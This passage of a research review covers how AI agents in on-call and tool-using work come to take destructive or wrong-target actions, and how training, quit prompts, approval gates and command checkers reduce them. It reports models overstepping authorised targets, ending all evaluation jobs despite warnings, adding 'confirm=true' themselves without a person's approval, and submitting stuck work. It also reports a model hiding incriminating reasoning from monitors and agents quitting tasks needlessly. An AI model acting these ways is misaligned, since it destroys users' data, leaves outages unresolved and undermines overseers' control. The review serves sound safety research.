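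They tested this on tasks in a real command line, where harmful actions included deleting files and dropping databases. The penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The small model succeeded at only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference within the noise. Because it failed most tasks either way, this test can't show whether the penalty would make a competent agent less capable. On simpler simulated tasks, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero.

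A penalty without a reward for success taught the model to do nothing, and its success rate fell to zero in every training run. Li and Shi therefore keep the reward for the outcome and penalise only specific actions, never a lack of progress. They also reward the correct alternative and include a few demonstrations of it early in training. In the case of the stuck node, the alternative is to ask which node to wipe. The demonstrations matter because a model that never asks during training can't earn a reward for asking.

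A model trained to ask for approval before irreversible actions may not do so with new tools. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to get approval before any irreversible action in office tasks. The untrained model broke this rule 94 times in 498 tasks, and after training it never did. They then tested the models on an online shop with tools they had never seen. The untrained model took 7 irreversible actions without approval in 547 tasks, while models trained with the two basic versions of the method took 24 and 37. Another version, meant to teach the model when to decline, raised the count to 64. Labelling each tool's effects in its description and varying the tools' names in training reduced the 24 only to 19, a difference that could be chance. The models had apparently learned to associate confirming with particular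 tool names.

They also never learned to ask which object the user meant. When two contacts had the same first name, no version of the model asked, and one invited the wrong person to a meeting in 22 of 45 tasks. In other tasks, two calendar events had the same title but different dates. The same version deleted the wrong event in 12 of 29 cases. It almost never deleted anything without approval in these tests, so most of those deletions must have followed a "yes". The simulated user approved whatever the model proposed, which makes r zero. An agent trained with such a user learns to request approval, but it gets no benefit from describing the target well enough for someone to spot a mistake.

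*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains a model with patient and impatient simulated users. It fixes the number of questions in advance, so the training improves what the model asks but doesn't teach it when to ask. An on-call agent would need to train with simulated engineers who vary in patience, reply time and attention, and who sometimes don't answer.

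### Telling an agent when to stop

Changing an agent's instructions is easier than retraining it. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. One version of the prompt mentioned that the agent could quit. Another required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

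| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, told it may quit | Safety, told when it must quit | Tasks quit under the explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, explicit rules about when to stop raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only offering the option to stop raised safety by 0.17. So an agent needs to know when to stop as well as how, although some of the weaker models ignored even explicit rules.

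The average loss of helpfulness was tiny partly because every task was vague and the simulator was set up to cause trouble. The test included no clear tasks on which quitting would have been a mistake. AgentAbstain's paired scoring would have exposed an agent that quit too readily. Most models also started with a helpfulness score of only about 1 out of 3, so their scores had little room to fall, though GPT-4o's still dropped from 1.16 to 0.85.

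If the agent quits during an outage, the service stays down. The explicit rules would also forbid nearly everything an on-call agent might do, because it can rarely rule out negative consequences, even for disconnecting a node. A better instruction would be to hold off on the irreversible command, take any approved step that limits the damage in the meantime, and ask a question that names the possible targets.

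### What developers report about their own models

Developers now test for destructive actions before they release a model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and safety that comes with the model, describes two such tests. One used a simulated system. The other had models continue from partway through recordings of real Claude Code sessions that were chosen because they contained destructive actions. According to *Claude Code*, a set of online notes on the card, Mythos Preview did something destructive in roughly 15–25% of these continuations, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because of how the sessions were chosen.

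According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, the card also describes an error during the company's internal use of the model. Someone asked the model to end one evaluation, and it ended every evaluation job on the system despite explicit warnings to be careful.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which the model faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it was authorised to act on. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

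Part of that gap reflects a poor starting point. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card, says Sol was much worse in this respect than Anthropic's models. It also warns that Astra is better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. A safeguard that reads this reasoning may therefore become less reliable, but one that reads the command and checks the system doesn't depend on the reasoning.

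These tests count harmful actions. A model could score better by asking at the right moments or by doing less, and the two would have very different effects in an outage.

### Judging an action unsafe and taking it anyway

An agent may recognise that an action is wrong and still take it. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Similarly, Trinh and colleagues found that in 45% of one category of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

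Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause in three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral Small 3.2). For each scenario, they had the model judge whether to allow or block a proposed action, and separately had it choose its next action from a list that included the proposed one. The models sometimes judged correctly that policy forbade an action and still preferred to take it.

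The researchers tested one possible explanation, that the model loses track of the danger when it turns to choosing, and found that the information was still there. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity during judgement whether an action was forbidden, then applied it unchanged to the activity during choice. Given one forbidden and one permitted action, the classifier ranked them correctly 76–88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

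They then altered the model's internal activity directly. One change pushed its judgement strongly towards "block", and another of equal size pushed its choice away from the forbidden action. The first change shifted the choice only 1.0–3.6% as much as the second did. Judging and choosing seem to rely on largely separate internal mechanisms, so a model can get better at recognising danger without acting more safely.

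The experiment covers medium-sized models and measures which action a model preferred without letting it act, so it doesn't show how often a deployed agent ignores its own judgement. Still, its results are a reason not to rely on a prompt such as "consider whether this is safe before you continue". Training should score what the agent does. The harness can also ask the model separately whether the command is safe and hold it if the answer is "block", even if the model would prefer to run it. A wrong "allow" would still let an unsafe command through.

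### Asking tools and approval gates

The simplest addition to a harness is a tool for asking the user. Claude Code has one, and Ji and colleagues suspected that such a tool explains why one model asked more often in one harness than in another. With this tool, the harness can display a question prominently, record when the agent asked it and hold related commands until the user answers. The models in HiL-Bench had such a tool and mostly failed to use it well, so adding one doesn't give the agent better judgement.

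A gate doesn't wait for the agent to have doubts. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The harness asks the user to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling. The harness runs it.
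- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A separate language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

This reserves the slower, less predictable check for cases that a label can't settle. A general shell command would belong under "maybe", because the same tool can list files or delete them. But the guard only lets the user approve or reject, so it would not help an engineer choose between two nodes unless the agent had listed both.

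Magentic-UI has a separate rule for clarifying questions, under which the agent may ask the user to clarify a task but should first do its best to finish it with other agents' help. This suits a search for a web page but not a wipe, because a wrong attempt can't be undone. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at the rule through informal use and say they had no ground truth for when an agent should interrupt the user. A simulator in which the true target and the harm from delay are known could provide it.

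Many real systems have no confirmation gate. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Either the server that provides the tool or the host application, which serves as the agent's harness, can request approval, but each often relies on the other to do so. The study estimates that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation. Of 41 open-source hosts and development kits, 32 have no approval step by default. One database server asks the user to confirm before it drops a database, but drops it without confirmation if the host can't display the prompt.

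Yao and colleagues paired a sample of tools with 25 of these applications and calculated what different defaults would do.

| Default | Destructive tools that run without approval | Destructive tools refused because nobody can be asked | Harmless tools that prompt the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host displays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Host prompts unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
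| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The figures count each pair once, however often people use it. The "harmless" tools are ones that a first automatic screen had flagged as possibly destructive. Prompting by default closes most of the gap, but it prompts for so many harmless tools that approval fatigue would soon set in. Accurate labels would reduce both problems. Refusing to run a command when no one answers is the safest default for data, but during an outage it would often block the right command too.

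Some tools require the caller to add "confirm=true" before they delete anything. In live tests on five hosts and development kits, the model added it itself, without approval from a person.

### A valid command can have the wrong target

Software can also check a command before it runs. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that tests whether a shell command is well formed, whether the program exists and whether it accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When it gave no verdict on one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors. A typical check took less than 3 milliseconds.

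Four in five of the test commands were invalid. If only 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false, and sending each one to an engineer would waste time during an outage. At the stuck-node prices, a 10% false-alarm rate adds an average of about $1,000 to the cost of each valid command if an engineer takes two minutes to reply, but about $42 if the agent gets the alarm instead and rechecks the command in five seconds. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and just giving a warning for doubtful options. The syntax and missing-program checks caught half of the errors and never rejected a valid command.

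None of this would have helped GitLab, because the command that emptied db1 was well formed, the program existed and the directory was there. Commands to wipe prod-db-4 and prod-db-7 are equally valid. The engineer's intention determines which one is wrong, but that intention appears nowhere in the command or on the server, and Althoubi's checker doesn't assess it.

The same study tested edits to program files, where a tool can at least check that it has found what the edit describes. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, because two functions had the same name. Edits that gave line numbers were wrong 99.1% of the time after the file shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed harmlessly if the tool required an exact match and refused when there was more than one match.

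A deletion tool could work the same way. The command would include the node's full name and a fact from the message the engineer approved, such as "stopped copying at 01:52". The tool would not run if the node did not match both. This would catch a swapped name or a node that has recovered since the approval.

### Learned judgement and fixed gates

OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison between better training and an added check. Tenten's *GPT-6 Astra computer use cyber deployment* gives the rates of unintended behaviour on an internal computer-use test, with and without an automatic reviewer called Auto-Review.

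| Model | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Astra, the newer model, did better without the reviewer than Sol did with it. The reviewer removed about 80% of Sol's unintended behaviour but only 25% of Astra's, perhaps because a better model's remaining mistakes are harder for another model to recognise. A gate that asks a person, or compares the command with an approved name, might catch different mistakes.

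Whether human confirmation is worth the delay depends on how reliable the agent is. Unintended behaviour isn't the same as a wrong target, but suppose the rates were equal. In an expensive outage, confirming a wipe costs $10,050 if the reply takes two minutes. It would save an average of $99,000 with an agent that is wrong 22% of the time, $10,800 at 2.4% and $8,100 at 1.8%. Confirming every wipe could therefore cost slightly more than it saves with the best agents. These averages cover both clear and ambiguous commands, so an agent that finds two matching nodes should still ask. When nothing is down, confirmation is worthwhile for any of these agents.

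A fixed gate also applies the same check in an emergency as at any other time, so it needs written exceptions for outages and approved holding actions. A trained agent can adapt to situations nobody foresaw. It can ask for confirmation early and keep working while it waits, whereas a gate triggers only when the agent is ready to run the command.

Gates and learned behaviour also need different upkeep. With a gate, somebody has to label every new tool, and a gate that looks for deletions will miss one inside a script. Althoubi's checker could extract a list of options for only 91% of the programs. But a gate keeps working when the company changes models, while learned behaviour needs testing again with each new model. Kovalenko and Redchych's evidence suggests it also needs testing again with each new set of tools.

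Most companies should both train the agent to ask and build a gate into its tools. The gate should treat new tools as destructive until someone has labelled them. The agent should be able to ask for confirmation before any command, but never to remove a gate.

### A test with a real clock

The stuck-node test proposed earlier could measure both if researchers ran it on agents with and without training to ask, each with and without a gate. Each incident would have two versions, one in which the engineer's message identifies a single node and one in which it fits two.

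The simulated service should lose money in real time, including while the model reasons, so that long deliberation counts against the model. The simulated engineer should usually take between two minutes and an hour to reply, sometimes never reply, and miss wrong targets about as often as real engineers do in drills. Some incidents should offer a holding action, and half of all incidents should use tools that did not appear in the model's training.

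The main score would be the total loss from the outage, destroyed data and interruptions. The researchers should also report wrong-target commands, needless questions and minutes of waiting separately, since an agent that asks too often can have the same total loss as one that asks too rarely. They can then count how often the agent failed to ask when the decision rule called for a question, and how often it asked when the rule didn't.

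To be 95% confident that an agent chooses the wrong target less than 2.2% of the time, researchers would need about 135 runs with no such errors, or about 215 with one. Shortening the waits would change what the test measures, but researchers can do the runs in parallel, so even those with an hour's wait for a reply would fit into an afternoon.
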